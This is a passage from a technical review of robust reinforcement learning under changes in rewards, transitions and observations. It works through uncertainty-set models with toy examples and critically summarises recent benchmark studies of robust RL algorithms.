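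The experiment used a 3 × 4 grid with two exits, one with a reward of 1 and the other −1. Nikulski and colleagues varied the penalty for each step and the probability that the agent moves in the intended direction. They trained the full method on four combinations and tested it on 620, supplying the true weights each time. They compared it with a standard successor-feature method trained on the same four tasks, and with versions trained with only the penalty or only the movement probability varying.

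| Method | Mean error in Q | States with the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Standard successor features | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Only the charge varied in training | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Only the dynamics varied in training | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The version that trained with a fixed reward had the worst value estimates but the second-best policy. This supports the fixed-reward assumption as a way to find a policy, though not as a description of the task. However, the reward change was mild. A larger penalty per step lowers every reward by the same amount until the agent reaches an exit, so it changes the ranking of policies only through the length of the episode. The two exits kept their rewards; if those rewards had been swapped, an agent that ignored the change would have headed for the wrong exit.

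### Coupled rewards and transitions

The methods that plan for a joint worst case assume that rewards and transitions vary independently. In practice, one event may affect both. Suppose the owner waives the damage charge while the floor is slippery. The robot then faces either a dry floor with the charge or a slippery floor without it, and its worst-case values are 0.57 for fast driving and 0.60 for slow driving. Assuming independence adds the case of a slippery floor with the charge, which lowers the worst-case values to 0.24 for fast driving and 0.57 for slow driving.

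Coupling between rewards and transitions within a state is manageable if the reward does not depend on the next state. Grand-Clément shows that the usual results hold when the set of reward-kernel pairs for each state is convex and closed, and Nature chooses a pair separately for each state. He notes that most work on joint uncertainty assumes that rewards do not depend on the next state.

If the reward depends on the next state, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a task that has one action and one uncertain step. The agent moves to one person in a group where some people know each other. Nature chooses the probabilities, and the penalty for landing on someone is the total probability that Nature has given to that person's acquaintances. Nature maximises the expected penalty by spreading the probability evenly over the largest circle of people who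 all know each other. With k people in the circle, the expected penalty is 1 − 1/k. Computing the worst case therefore gives the size of the largest circle, and no efficient algorithm is known for finding that size. The problem is hard because the expected reward multiplies each probability by a reward that changes with the probabilities.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that, even when the reward is fixed, no robust Bellman update converges to the right values if the choices are coupled across states. Gadot and colleagues could allow one budget for the whole reward function because they knew the kernel, and the return is linear in the reward.

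A worst-case policy can also be needlessly cautious if the agent sees its rewards at deployment. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that cannot react to its rewards does best by choosing at random each time, for an expected total of 5. An agent that tries one action, looks at the reward and then sticks with the better action gets an expected total of 9.5. This advantage disappears if mixtures of the two reward functions are also possible, because both actions can then give ½ and the agent learns nothing by trying one.

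## What happens when the features change

In a linear MDP, a change in the true features φ(s,a) usually changes both the reward and the transitions. Engineers may also say that the features have changed when a sensor drifts, or when the old features stop describing the world well. A model that changes only the transitions can capture more of the shift in some of these situations than in others.

Suppose a technician recalibrates the warehouse robot's motor so that the medium setting is almost as fast as the fast one. The true features of medium driving change from (½, ½) to (0.2, 0.8). This raises the immediate reward for medium driving from 0.15 to 0.24 and, on the dry floor, lowers the robot's chance of arriving upright from 97.5% to 96%.

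A new camera lens changes only what the robot perceives. The robot may compute the wrong features and pick the wrong action, but each action in each state still has the same reward and results.

The old features can also fail to represent the new transitions. Suppose new wheels shake the box at medium speed, so it arrives upright only 80% of the time, while slow and fast driving still succeed 100% and 95% of the time. With features of (½, ½), the success rate for medium driving must be halfway between the other two, at 97.5%, so no choice of factor distributions gives 80%.

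A dynamics shift can make some feature vectors more common without changing the features of any state and action. In the earlier example with a 10% risk of breakdown after each step, the agent spends about 3.5 of its ten steps in the fail state, compared with none in training. Its logged features would look very different, although only P has changed. To detect a real feature shift, engineers have to compare the features of the same state and action in both environments.

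### When the true features change

Let θ = (1, 0), and suppose the features of one action, A, change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5). The reward for A falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and its next-state distribution changes from 0.9μ₁ + 0.1μ₂ to 0.5μ₁ + 0.5μ₂.

In a d-rectangular set, Nature cannot change the features, but it can produce the new kernel by replacing μ₁ with about 0.556μ₁ + 0.444μ₂. If μ₁ and μ₂ never lead to the same state, this requires an uncertainty level of at least 0.444. The reward stays at 0.9. The replacement also affects every other state-action pair that uses μ₁. For example, an action with features (1, 0) would follow μ₂ 44% of the time, although it actually still follows μ₁.

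Suppose the same state has another action, B, whose features (0.7, 0.3) do not change. Suppose also that μ₁ always leads to a state worth 5 and μ₂ to a state worth 2, and that only this step's transitions are uncertain.

| Model | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Real deployment | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Nature replaces μ₁ as above | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Worst case with a fail state, ρ = 0.444 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

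The guarantee of 3.5 holds, because A actually earns 4.0. But the robust agent picks A even though B is better. A larger ρ doesn't change this choice, because the worst-case value of A exceeds that of B by 0.2 + 0.6(1 − ρ), which is positive at every ρ.

A designer who expects the features to change could instead let Nature move weight between the two factors, which are worth 6 and 2 including the immediate reward. If up to 0.4 of A's weight can move from the first factor to the second, A's worst-case value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.0, which is exactly right, and the agent picks B. This works only if the designer knows that A's features are less certain than B's. If 0.4 of B's weight could also move, B's worst-case value would fall to 3.2 and the agent would go back to A.

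The errors in the reward and the transitions are now on a common scale. Suppose at most a share δ of the weight moves for any state and action, and each θ_i lies between 0 and 1. Then the reward changes by at most δ, and so does the next-state distribution in TV distance. The earlier bound on the change in a policy's value becomes

Hδ + δH(H − 1)/2 = δH(H + 1)/2.

With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10, the reward contributes 0.1 to this bound and the transitions 0.45.

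### Perturbing the mixture weights

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define an uncertainty set that perturbs the weights of a mixture instead of its components. A linear mixture MDP reverses what the agent knows in a linear MDP. The agent knows d possible next-state distributions, or modes, for each state and action, but not the weights, which are the same for every state and action. With m_i for the modes and β for the weights, the set is

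U_h(s,a) = { Σ_i β_i m_i(·|s,a) : D(β, β⁰_h) ≤ ρ },

where β⁰ holds the training weights, β is non-negative and sums to one, and D can be TV distance or the KL or χ² divergence.

For the robot, the modes could be the dry floor and the sealed floor, with all the weight on the dry floor in training. With TV distance and ρ = 1, the set contains every mixture of the two. The worst case is the sealed floor alone, so the robot correctly drives slowly. The d-rectangular set with a common ρ of 0.55 led to fast driving, but this set does not, because the difference between its modes already includes the sealant's larger effect on fast driving.

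This set can be much smaller than the usual ones. Liu and Xu give an example with three states, two modes, equal weights and ρ = 1/8. The mixture set is a line segment, and the smallest TV ball that covers it has a radius of 0.1 and contains distributions that no mixture of the modes can produce. They draw a similar example for the d-rectangular set. But they warn that the mixture set is not always less conservative and that the comparison is not quite fair, because each model needs different prior knowledge. A smaller set may also leave out the real change. If somebody spills oil and slow driving succeeds only 60% of the time, no mixture of the dry and sealed floors will match, since slow driving succeeds at least 95% of the time on both.

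The guarantees apply to learning from a log of K episodes. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. C measures how well the log covers what the best robust policy would encounter.

| Distance | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| TV | dH²C / √K |
| KL | dH²C e^(H/λ) / (ρ√K) |
| χ² | d(√ρ H³ + H²)C / √K |

The KL bound assumes that the variable in its dual formula stays above some λ > 0. With H = 10 and λ = 1, the exponential factor is about 22,000. All three bounds assume a minimum probability for every next state that can occur in training, which rules out continuous motion. The algorithm with these guarantees has to solve an optimization problem that Liu and Xu call computationally intractable, so they ran two simpler versions that lack the guarantees.

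They tested these versions on a problem with five states and three steps, changing the weights at the first step from (0, 0.9, 0.1) to (q, 1 − q, 0). The robust policies beat the non-robust ones when the change was large. But for any q above 0, the new weights lie outside every KL or χ² set around the true training weights, because the first mode had zero weight in training. The results are therefore evidence about how the policies perform, but they don't test the worst-case guarantees.

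The reward stays fixed in this model. Liu and Xu's log doesn't record rewards, so the agent must be given them in advance. If action A had μ₁ and μ₂ as its modes, a TV radius of 0.4 would be just large enough to include A's new kernel, but A's reward would stay at 0.9.

A designer could fix this by giving each mode its own reward. This could also represent linked changes in reward and transitions, such as a penalty for damage that the owner drops when the floor is slippery. Finding the worst case still means searching over d weights, so the extension adds little computation, but the designer has to know what penalty the owner would set in each mode.

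### When the old features stop fitting

Liu and Xu leave open what happens when the designer gets the modes wrong. For ordinary linear MDPs, researchers have studied such errors in the environment where the agent learns. Jin and colleagues allow the true reward and transitions to differ from linear ones by up to ζ, which adds a term of order ζdH² to their bound on the average shortfall. With d = H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, ζdH² is 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, and more training doesn't reduce it. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtains a term of the same order when the error is small on average rather than for every state and action.

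*Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) proves that, on some problems, no algorithm can avoid a total loss that grows in proportion to both the modelling error and the length of training.

These results assume that the agent collects data in the environment that doesn't fit. In robust learning, the training environment may fit perfectly, and the misfit appears only at deployment. If the deployment reward and transitions are within ζ of a model in the uncertainty set, the bound on changes in value implies that the real value can fall below the guarantee by at most ζH(H + 1)/2, or 0.55 with ζ = 0.01 and a horizon of 10. For example, the earlier guarantee for medium driving with ρ = 0.1 was 0.7625, but the shaking wheels lower its real value to 0.71.

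Robust values can be nonlinear in the features even when the original transitions are linear. Suppose slow driving always leads to a state worth 4, fast driving to one worth 8, and medium driving to each half the time. If Nature can separately move 0.1 of each action's probability to a fail state worth 0, the worst-case means are 3.6 for slow, 7.2 for fast and 5.2 for medium. Medium driving is now below the halfway value of 5.4. Ghosh and colleagues note that many common function classes have this problem, because a robust Bellman update can take a function outside its class. Their algorithm can use more general functions than linear ones, but it keeps the reward fixed.

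Forcing robust values back into a linear form can also stop repeated updates from converging. Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025) handle this for χ² uncertainty sets by holding the target values fixed during each block of updates (*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning With Linear Function Approximation*).

### When only perception changes

Suppose half the aisles are dry and half are sealed, and the robot can tell them apart with its camera. It drives fast on the dry floor, which is worth 0.965, and slowly on the sealed floor, which is worth 0.665, for an average of 0.815. If a new lens makes each floor look like the other, the world's transitions and rewards stay the same, but the robot drives slowly on the dry floor and fast on the sealed floor, and the average falls to 0.64.

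We could model the new lens as a dynamics shift by treating the camera image as the state. When the image shows a dry floor, fast driving now ends in an upright arrival 40% of the time instead of 95%. The reward for each image and action stays the same, because the speed bonus doesn't depend on the floor. But if the owner gave the bonus only on dry floors, swapping the images would change that reward too. If the lens made both floors look alike, the image might no longer be enough to predict the next state, so it could not serve as the state of an MDP.

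Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model perception separately. In their state-adversarial MDP, an adversary shows the agent a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), while the reward and the next state still depend on the true state s. For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) { r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

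The reward is now inside the minimum because the adversary can trick the agent into an action that earns less, even though it can't change the reward function.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a problem may have no policy that is best in every state. Suppose the adversary can show the robot either floor at any time. The robot can guarantee itself 0.965 on the dry floor only if it drives fast whatever it sees, and 0.665 on the sealed floor only if it drives slowly whatever it sees, so no policy can guarantee both. Zhang and colleagues also show that a randomized policy can beat every deterministic one, unlike in an ordinary MDP.

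However, the adversary can do little harm if the policy responds similarly to the true state and the false one. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss by a constant times the largest TV distance between the policy's action probabilities in the two states. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 182 and no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.055. They use the bound mainly to justify a training penalty on policies that react strongly to small changes in the input. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead trains the agent and the adversary in turn.

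*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) argues that the true and false states usually have the same best action, and that if they always do, the ordinary optimal policy is already robust. A shared best action is plausible when the false state comes from slight noise in an image, but the robot's two floors require different actions.

Later work also measures how robust an existing policy is. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) computes guaranteed minimums for agents whose objective includes risk as well as average reward. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a sensor's error probabilities can change before a policy's value drops below a chosen threshold. The worst-case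 value never rises as the permitted change grows, so they can find the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. Each search takes polynomial time if the errors can depend on the agent's history, but may take exponential time if they can depend only on the state and action.

For example, if the robot's camera mistakes each floor for the other with probability δ, the robot's average value is 0.815 − 0.175δ. A robot that ignores the camera and always drives fast averages 0.7725, so the camera is worth using only if it is wrong less than about 24% of the time.

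A change in perception can become a dynamics shift if the designer treats the agent's belief, the probability it gives to each true state after its observations, as the state. Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, study agents whose models of both the sensors and the transitions are wrong. They show that the resulting change in how beliefs evolve is at most a constant times the sum of the two errors, measured in total variation distance. The cost function stays fixed, and the expected cost for a given belief is the cost averaged over the true states, weighted by their probabilities under that belief.

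This translation is exact only if the agent knows how its sensors now behave. If the robot knows that its camera is wrong 40% of the time, it will always drive fast and average 0.7725. If it still trusts the camera, its beliefs are wrong, so it misjudges its expected rewards as well as its next states, and it averages 0.745. Demirci and colleagues give separate bounds for an agent with such mistaken beliefs, which is the more realistic case after an unnoticed fault.

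### Spurious correlation

An agent can also fail when its sensors work and every state and action keeps its features. Ding, Shi and colleagues give an example in *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), where a car trains in heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. It may learn to judge traffic by brightness, and then fail when an event fills the roads at night. They model human activity as a hidden variable that influences several parts of the next state, and they let its distribution change at deployment. The reward doesn't depend on this variable.

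This is a dynamics shift that changes which combinations of features occur. It is not one of the three kinds of feature shift, and a large enough set of transition kernels will contain it. But an ordinary set also contains many unrelated changes, and planning for them can produce the wrong policy. Ding and colleagues construct problems in which the ordinary robust policy falls short of theirs by at least H/8 in the worst case over the hidden variable, whatever uncertainty level the ordinary method uses. The result requires that the hidden variable's distribution can change by more than ½ in total variation distance.

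Their practical method replaces one part of a recorded state, such as the brightness, with a very different value from an otherwise similar record. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward. They compared an agent trained this way with a standard agent and two agents trained on randomly perturbed states, in eight driving and manipulation tasks. When they broke the correlation between brightness and traffic, their agent scored 0.99, where 1 is the standard agent's score in training conditions. The standard agent scored 0.56, and the two agents trained on perturbed states scored 0.54 and 0.55. On a road-crossing task, those two scored 0.47 and 0.60, below the standard agent's 0.81.

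A perfect correlation between features breaks the condition that a linear learner's features cover every direction. If brightness and traffic always rise and fall together, a regression can't identify which of them affects the value, however many records it has. Replacing one of them in the records can supply the missing combinations, but Ding and colleagues warn that this sometimes also breaks a real causal link and lowers performance.

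## Experiments that perturb only the transitions

In most papers that keep the reward fixed, researchers train a policy in a simulator, change a physical constant or a transition probability, and score the policy with the original reward function. This measures how much performance a robust method gains under that change and how much it loses when nothing changes. Because the researchers choose the change themselves, the test can't show whether real deployments change in this way, or whether the reward changes too, as it would if a warehouse owner revised its charges.

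### A test problem small enough to solve by hand

Liu and Xu tested their robust online algorithm, DR-LSVI-UCB, on a linear MDP with five states and three decisions. The agent earns nothing at the first step and 1 for each later step in a goal state. Its first action determines its chance of jumping straight to the goal. If it doesn't jump, it almost always moves to an intermediate state, where it earns less and gets another chance. There is also a fail state. In training, a jump to the goal always succeeds. In the tests, a jump at the first step lands in the fail state with probability q, and almost nothing else changes.

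Liu and Xu let the chance of a direct jump vary by up to 10, 20 or 30 percentage points either side of 30%. They set the uncertainty level to 0.5 for the one factor distribution that q alters and to 0 for all the others. The ordinary algorithm, LSVI-UCB, got more reward than the robust one when q was small and much less when q was moderate or large.

Liu and Xu plotted averages over test runs, but the exact values follow from the rewards and probabilities they list.

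| Margin | Ordinary, q = 0 | Robust, q = 0 | Ordinary, q = 1 | Robust, q = 1 | Robust policy is better when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.42 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 20 points | 1.62 | 1.32 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
| 30 points | 1.78 | 1.44 | 0.58 | 1.44 | 0.28 |

With the widest margin, the robust agent can reduce its chance of a direct jump to zero, so q doesn't affect it. This costs 0.34, or 19% of the ordinary policy's return, if nothing changes, and gains 0.86 if every jump fails. (Liu and Xu's own formula gives a switching point of 0.4 for this margin, but it doesn't match the model they describe.)

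The robust policy differs from the ordinary one only if the uncertainty level is above the switching point in the last column. Liu and Xu also tried levels of 0.3 and 0.4, and found that higher levels made the agent more robust. With the narrowest margin, neither level is high enough to change the best policy.

The result also depends on specifying in advance where the change will occur. If every factor at every step had the same uncertainty level, Nature could make the move to the intermediate state fail as often as the jump to the goal. Jumping would then remain the best choice at any level below 1, so the robust policy would match the ordinary one.

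The robust policy doesn't help with the simplest change in the reward either. Every reward in this problem is a multiple of the goal's payoff of 1, so if that payoff falls to 0.5 and the transitions stay the same, both policies earn half as much. With the widest margin, the ordinary policy earns 0.89 and the robust one earns 0.72, although its guarantee was 1.44.

### A payoff fixed by contract

Liu and Xu's second test suits the fixed-reward assumption much better. It uses an American put option, which gives its holder the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, here 100, at any time before the option expires. The asset starts at a price between 95 and 105, then rises or falls by 2% at each step, for up to 10 steps. If the agent exercises the option when the price is s, it receives max(0, 100 − s) and the episode ends. The agent receives no reward for waiting.

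The price rose with probability 0.5 in training and between 0.15 and 0.85 in the tests. The robust policies' average rewards varied less across these markets than the ordinary policy's, and were higher when rises were much more common than in training.

Suppose the price is 98 and can move only once more before the option expires. Exercising now pays 2. Waiting pays 0.04 if the price rises and 3.96 if it falls, which averages 2.00 in training, so the agent loses nothing by waiting. With more moves left, waiting can be worth more than exercising, because the holder profits from a large fall but can't lose from a large rise. But if the real probability of a rise is 0.85, waiting for the last move is worth only 0.63, and if it is 0.15, waiting is worth 3.37. A policy that exercises early therefore protects the holder in a rising market but misses gains in a falling one.

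The reward stays fixed because the contract specifies the payoff. A rising market changes how likely each price is, but not what the holder receives at that price. The payoff depends only on the current price and the agent's action, so changing the transition probabilities can't change r(s,a) indirectly. A designer would need a different model only for something like a new brokerage fee or a seller who can't pay.

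Even here, the designer can choose a poor uncertainty set. If price moves grew from 2% to 3%, only the transitions would change, but neither of the two possible next prices would match one from training. The TV distance between the old and new distributions would therefore be 1, as with the robot that moved a centimetre too far.

### Changing the physics of simulated machines

*DR-SAC* introduces a robust version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The robust version learns from a fixed log of a million transitions and optimizes its policy for the worst transition kernel within a KL ball. The paper tests it on five simulated control tasks, including swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and making a two-legged robot run (HalfCheetah).

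| Task | Change after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Engine power changed by 20% | 240 for DR-SAC, under 180 for all other algorithms |
| LunarLander | Engine power cut by 30% | 9.8 times SAC's score |
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | 35% better than SAC |
| HalfCheetah | Damping of the back joints changed by up to 50% | Above 6,300 for DR-SAC, while SAC falls below 5,950 |

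The factor of 9.8 is the largest gain in the paper. LunarLander scores can be negative, so a ratio can become very large when the lower score is close to zero. In HalfCheetah, the difference is only about 6%.

The paper trained DR-SAC at several uncertainty levels for each task and used the one that made it most robust. For the pendulum, this was 0.5, chosen from ten levels. An engineer who doesn't know the deployment conditions can't choose the level this way. In some tasks, the paper also trained RFQI, a rival robust algorithm, at the level chosen for DR-SAC. RFQI measures distance in TV instead of KL, so the same number defines a different uncertainty set and may not suit RFQI.

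The theory also doesn't explain all of these gains. In a simulated pendulum, the angle, speed and torque determine the next state exactly. KL sets exclude outcomes that never occur in training, so a longer pendulum is outside every KL set around the true training kernel. DR-SAC can plan for worse outcomes only because it estimates the transitions with a generative model, which produces a range of next states. The pendulum results therefore don't test a worst-case guarantee.

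Some of the tests went beyond the changes that DR-SAC is designed to handle. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, DR-SAC scored more than 75% higher than SAC at two of the levels of noise added to the agent's observations. Training for worse transitions can therefore also help when observations are noisy, though the theory doesn't guarantee this. All the agents had reached Cartpole's maximum score of 500 in training conditions, so this task couldn't show whether robustness lowers scores in those conditions.

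### Adapting with a little target data

An agent can be less cautious if it has some experience of the target environment. Lyu and colleagues designed their ODRL benchmark for this case. Its 80 locomotion tasks use four simulated robots and rescale friction or gravity, restrict the movement of some joints, or resize parts of the body. Another 24 tasks give a robotic hand stiff or short fingers, and 18 move the walls of a maze. In the mazes, the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, which stays in the same place when the walls move. Moving the goal would be a reward shift, which the benchmark excludes by definition.

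A score of 0 on the benchmark matches a random policy in the target environment, and 100 matches an expert one. In the main comparison, each method could take a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. No method was best on every kind of task. PAR, which lowers the reward for source data that look unlike the target, did best on locomotion but failed on the hand tasks, and no method achieved a meaningful score in the mazes. Ordinary SAC, trained on data from both environments without correction, did well on many tasks.

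Lyu and colleagues also found that a policy's score in the source was a poor predictor of its score in the target. On the tasks they examined, one method did well in the target but badly in the source, while DARC, which corrects the source rewards for differences in dynamics, tended to do the opposite. An engineer who picks a method by its score in the simulator could therefore end up with one that does badly in deployment, even when the reward stays the same.

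Xia and colleagues tested their 2026 method, which filters source records by cluster, on 32 of the friction and gravity tasks. It learned from a million source records and 5,000 target records. Its average score was 37.7, compared with 32.7 for the next-best method, DmC, which generates target-like records. IQL, an ordinary offline algorithm trained on the combined records, averaged 28.0. The next table gives the averages by size of shift.

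| Friction or gravity multiplied by | Xia and colleagues | DmC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.2 | 29.7 | 22.3 |
| 0.5 | 48.9 | 43.2 | 40.2 |
| 2 | 39.3 | 38.1 | 32.4 |
| 5 | 30.6 | 19.7 | 17.0 |

Their method had the highest average at every size of shift, and its lead was largest when friction or gravity was five times as strong. But its scores were far below an expert's. With friction or gravity multiplied by 5, the one-legged Hopper robot scored below 10 with every method. The scores are low both because of the shift and because the records come from partly trained policies. None of the multipliers is 1, so these results can't show how much, if at all, the method would lower scores if nothing had changed.

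Researchers still use this design. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ODRL's gravity and friction shifts, and *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) changes gravity, friction and the lengths of body parts.

### When the same scoring rule gives different rewards

*RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) assumes that the two environments share a rule for scoring transitions, but allows the expected reward r(s,a) to differ.

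This better describes the running robots, which earn reward for moving forward and lose some for effort. If friction falls to a tenth of its training value, a robot that pushes off from the same stance may slip and cover less ground, so it earns less at that step. Lyu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues use definitions in which r(s,a) is the same in both environments, but in these tasks only the rule r(s,a,s′) is the same.

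Won and colleagues' method assumes that similar improvements in behaviour increase reward in both the source and target environments. It pairs low-reward source transitions with high-reward ones, learns how they differ, and applies that difference to low-reward target transitions to create more training data. They tested it with gravity halved and with altered body parts, using 5,000 target records. Over 24 combinations of task and source data, its average score was 54.9, compared with 43.6 for the next-best method. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Xia and colleagues, who used a different mix of shifts and source data.

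The tests don't include a target environment that no longer rewards speed and penalises effort more heavily. In such an environment, the difference learned from the source could favour the wrong behaviour.

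## Experiments that change rewards, observations and transitions

Three recent studies disturb the agent's observations and rewards as well as its dynamics. In some of their tests, changing the observations reduced performance far more than changing the dynamics, and the best-performing method was not always one designed for the change being tested. The studies provide much less evidence about a new objective, because they changed the reward signal that the agent learned from but still scored the agent on the original task.

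### Noise in observations, actions and rewards

In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) present more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb an agent's observations, actions, rewards or surroundings. In one experiment, they trained the two-legged HalfCheetah robot with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and then added random noise to the finished policy's observations or actions. They instead added reward noise during training and tested the resulting policies without it.

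| Noise added to | Stage | Return with noise of 0.10 | Return with noise of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Testing | 901 | 616 |
| Actions | Testing | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards | Training | 6,812 | 6,351 |

Without noise, the return was 5,751. Observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 reduced it by 84%, and action noise reduced it by 34%.

A model that changes only the transitions covers the action noise but not the observation noise. If a motor adds an error to each command, the agent's chosen command leads to a different distribution of next states, so Wibowo and colleagues classify action noise as a transition shift. Observation noise changes only what the agent perceives.

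The policies trained with noisy rewards did 18% and 10% better than the ordinary one. Gu and colleagues suggest that disturbances during training may improve later performance. But the noise had a mean of zero, so it didn't change the expected reward for any action or the best policy. The gain may be partly luck, because Gu and colleagues used only three random seeds for single-agent tasks and acknowledge that the seed can strongly affect results.

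### Why equal noise levels are not equal shifts

The three rows of the table use the same standard deviations, but the size of the change that 0.10 represents differs between them. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a return of 5,751 averages about 5.8 per step, and reward noise of 0.10 is less than 2% of that. The errors mostly cancel over the episode, leaving a typical error of about 3 in the return. HalfCheetah's actions are six motor commands between −1 and 1, so action noise of 0.10 is 5% of the range. Its 17 observations include angles and speeds. An error of 0.10 radians in an angle is nearly 6 degrees, which could matter a lot for a running robot, while an error of 0.10 in the speed of a fast-moving leg may be trivial.

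The numbers also depend on the units. If the observations gave angles in degrees, noise of 0.10 would hardly affect them. Wibowo and colleagues, who tabulate these results, warn that equal standard deviations don't necessarily represent equally strong changes. The experiment shows that this policy performs badly under these disturbances, but not that observations matter more than dynamics in general.

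One partial remedy is to scale the noise to each sensor's normal variation, as *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does in one test. This makes noise in two sensors easier to compare, but it doesn't put camera noise on the same scale as a change in gravity or in a price.

Even on a common scale, the size of a change can be a poor guide to how much harm it does. Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action policy, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained it further on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse. At the largest changes they tested, the policy kept 0.95 of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 0.33 under image blur. The blur changed the images by 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and did almost no harm.

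The score in this test measures how closely the arms follow a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ends up in the mouse. The test also used only one policy, so it can't show whether robust training would have helped. But an engineer who prepared this robot only for changes in gravity would have missed a much more damaging change.

A better way to choose the size of each change is to measure how much that factor varies in practice. For this robot, hardware logs showed delays of 83 milliseconds and errors of 0.020 radians in the commands. Both correspond to the second of the benchmark's four severity levels, so the upper two levels are harsher than conditions on the real robot.

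### How far robust training helps

*RobustRLlib* contains 23 algorithms and 273 test configurations. In the main comparison, Chen and colleagues trained 14 robust and 6 ordinary algorithms, then froze the policies and tested them in 220 configurations. They used five training runs per algorithm and put the returns on a common scale. On this scale, 0 usually matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert or another strong reference.

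The robust algorithms scored higher on average at every level of severity, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the most severe. Both groups scored lower as the shifts grew. For the three simulated running and walking robots, the mildest shifts change gravity, body dimensions or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe change them by 40%.

All 220 configurations change the dynamics. Of these, 212 change something physical, such as gravity, friction, wind or motor strength. In the other eight, an adversary alters the agent's actions before they take effect, which is also a transition shift in Wibowo and colleagues' terms. The lead of 5 to 10 points is therefore good evidence that robust training helps when transitions change, but it is no evidence about changed observations or rewards.

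Some of the lead also comes from the algorithms that the robust methods build on. Three offline methods that learn a generative model of the dynamics beat the average ordinary algorithm by 9.8 points, but they beat IQL, the ordinary algorithm that all three extend, by only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). The two groups of online methods beat their base algorithms by 5.5 and 6.6 points. But two of these methods trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, so the extra training may explain part of their gain.

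The mildest shifts were also not entirely new to DR-SAC, which uses domain randomization, drawing new physical parameters for each training episode. For the running and walking robots, it drew gravity, body dimensions and motor strength from between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. The mildest tests used 0.9 and 1.1, the ends of that range.

### Whether a method's target predicts where it does best

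A smaller set of tests used only the one-legged Hopper robot and disturbed its observations, actions, dynamics and timing separately. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics, which it was designed for, and under delayed actions. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that distorts its observations, did best under disturbed observations and disturbed actions. The best offline method depended on the type of disturbance.

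Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target does not reliably predict where it will do best. For these two online methods, the target was a reasonable but incomplete guide, since each led on its own target and also on something else. A method designed for distorted observations did best under disturbed actions, which are a kind of transition shift. An engineer who expects faulty motors could therefore choose badly by considering only methods labelled as robust to changed dynamics.

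Agents that learn from images show a similar pattern. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark of such agents. In tasks with a simulated robotic hand, a method called PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training conditions, 56% with the hardest moving backgrounds and lighting, and 16% with the hardest change of camera view. Another method, SGQN, succeeded about 89%, 32% and 51% of the time in the same three conditions, so PIE-G did better when the backgrounds and lighting changed and SGQN did better when the camera view changed.

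They classify the moving backgrounds as a transition shift because they include the background in the state. A designer who left it out would call the same change a shift in perception. So whether a model with changing transitions covers the moving backgrounds depends partly on how the designer defines the state.

### Combined shifts

Chen and colleagues also tested several shifts at once on the strongest online and offline robust methods, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL. They used two tasks, Hopper and Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. Dynamics shifts were the most harmful in both tasks. Delay was the second most harmful in Hopper, lowering the score by about two-thirds, because a robot that balances as it moves will fall if its actions come late. In Pusher, the second most harmful change was moving the goal, which lowered the score by about a quarter. With all the shifts together,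 both methods scored less than half of what they did in normal conditions.

This supports the emphasis on transitions, but the sizes of the shifts again affect the ranking. In the Pusher test, the masses of the arm's links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values and the damping in its joints from 0.02 to 1,800 times, while the goal moved by 25 centimetres. With a narrower range of masses or a more distant goal, the order might have been different. The Hopper test is more convincing on this point because its ranges came from the training of a real humanoid robot, and the link masses varied only between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal.

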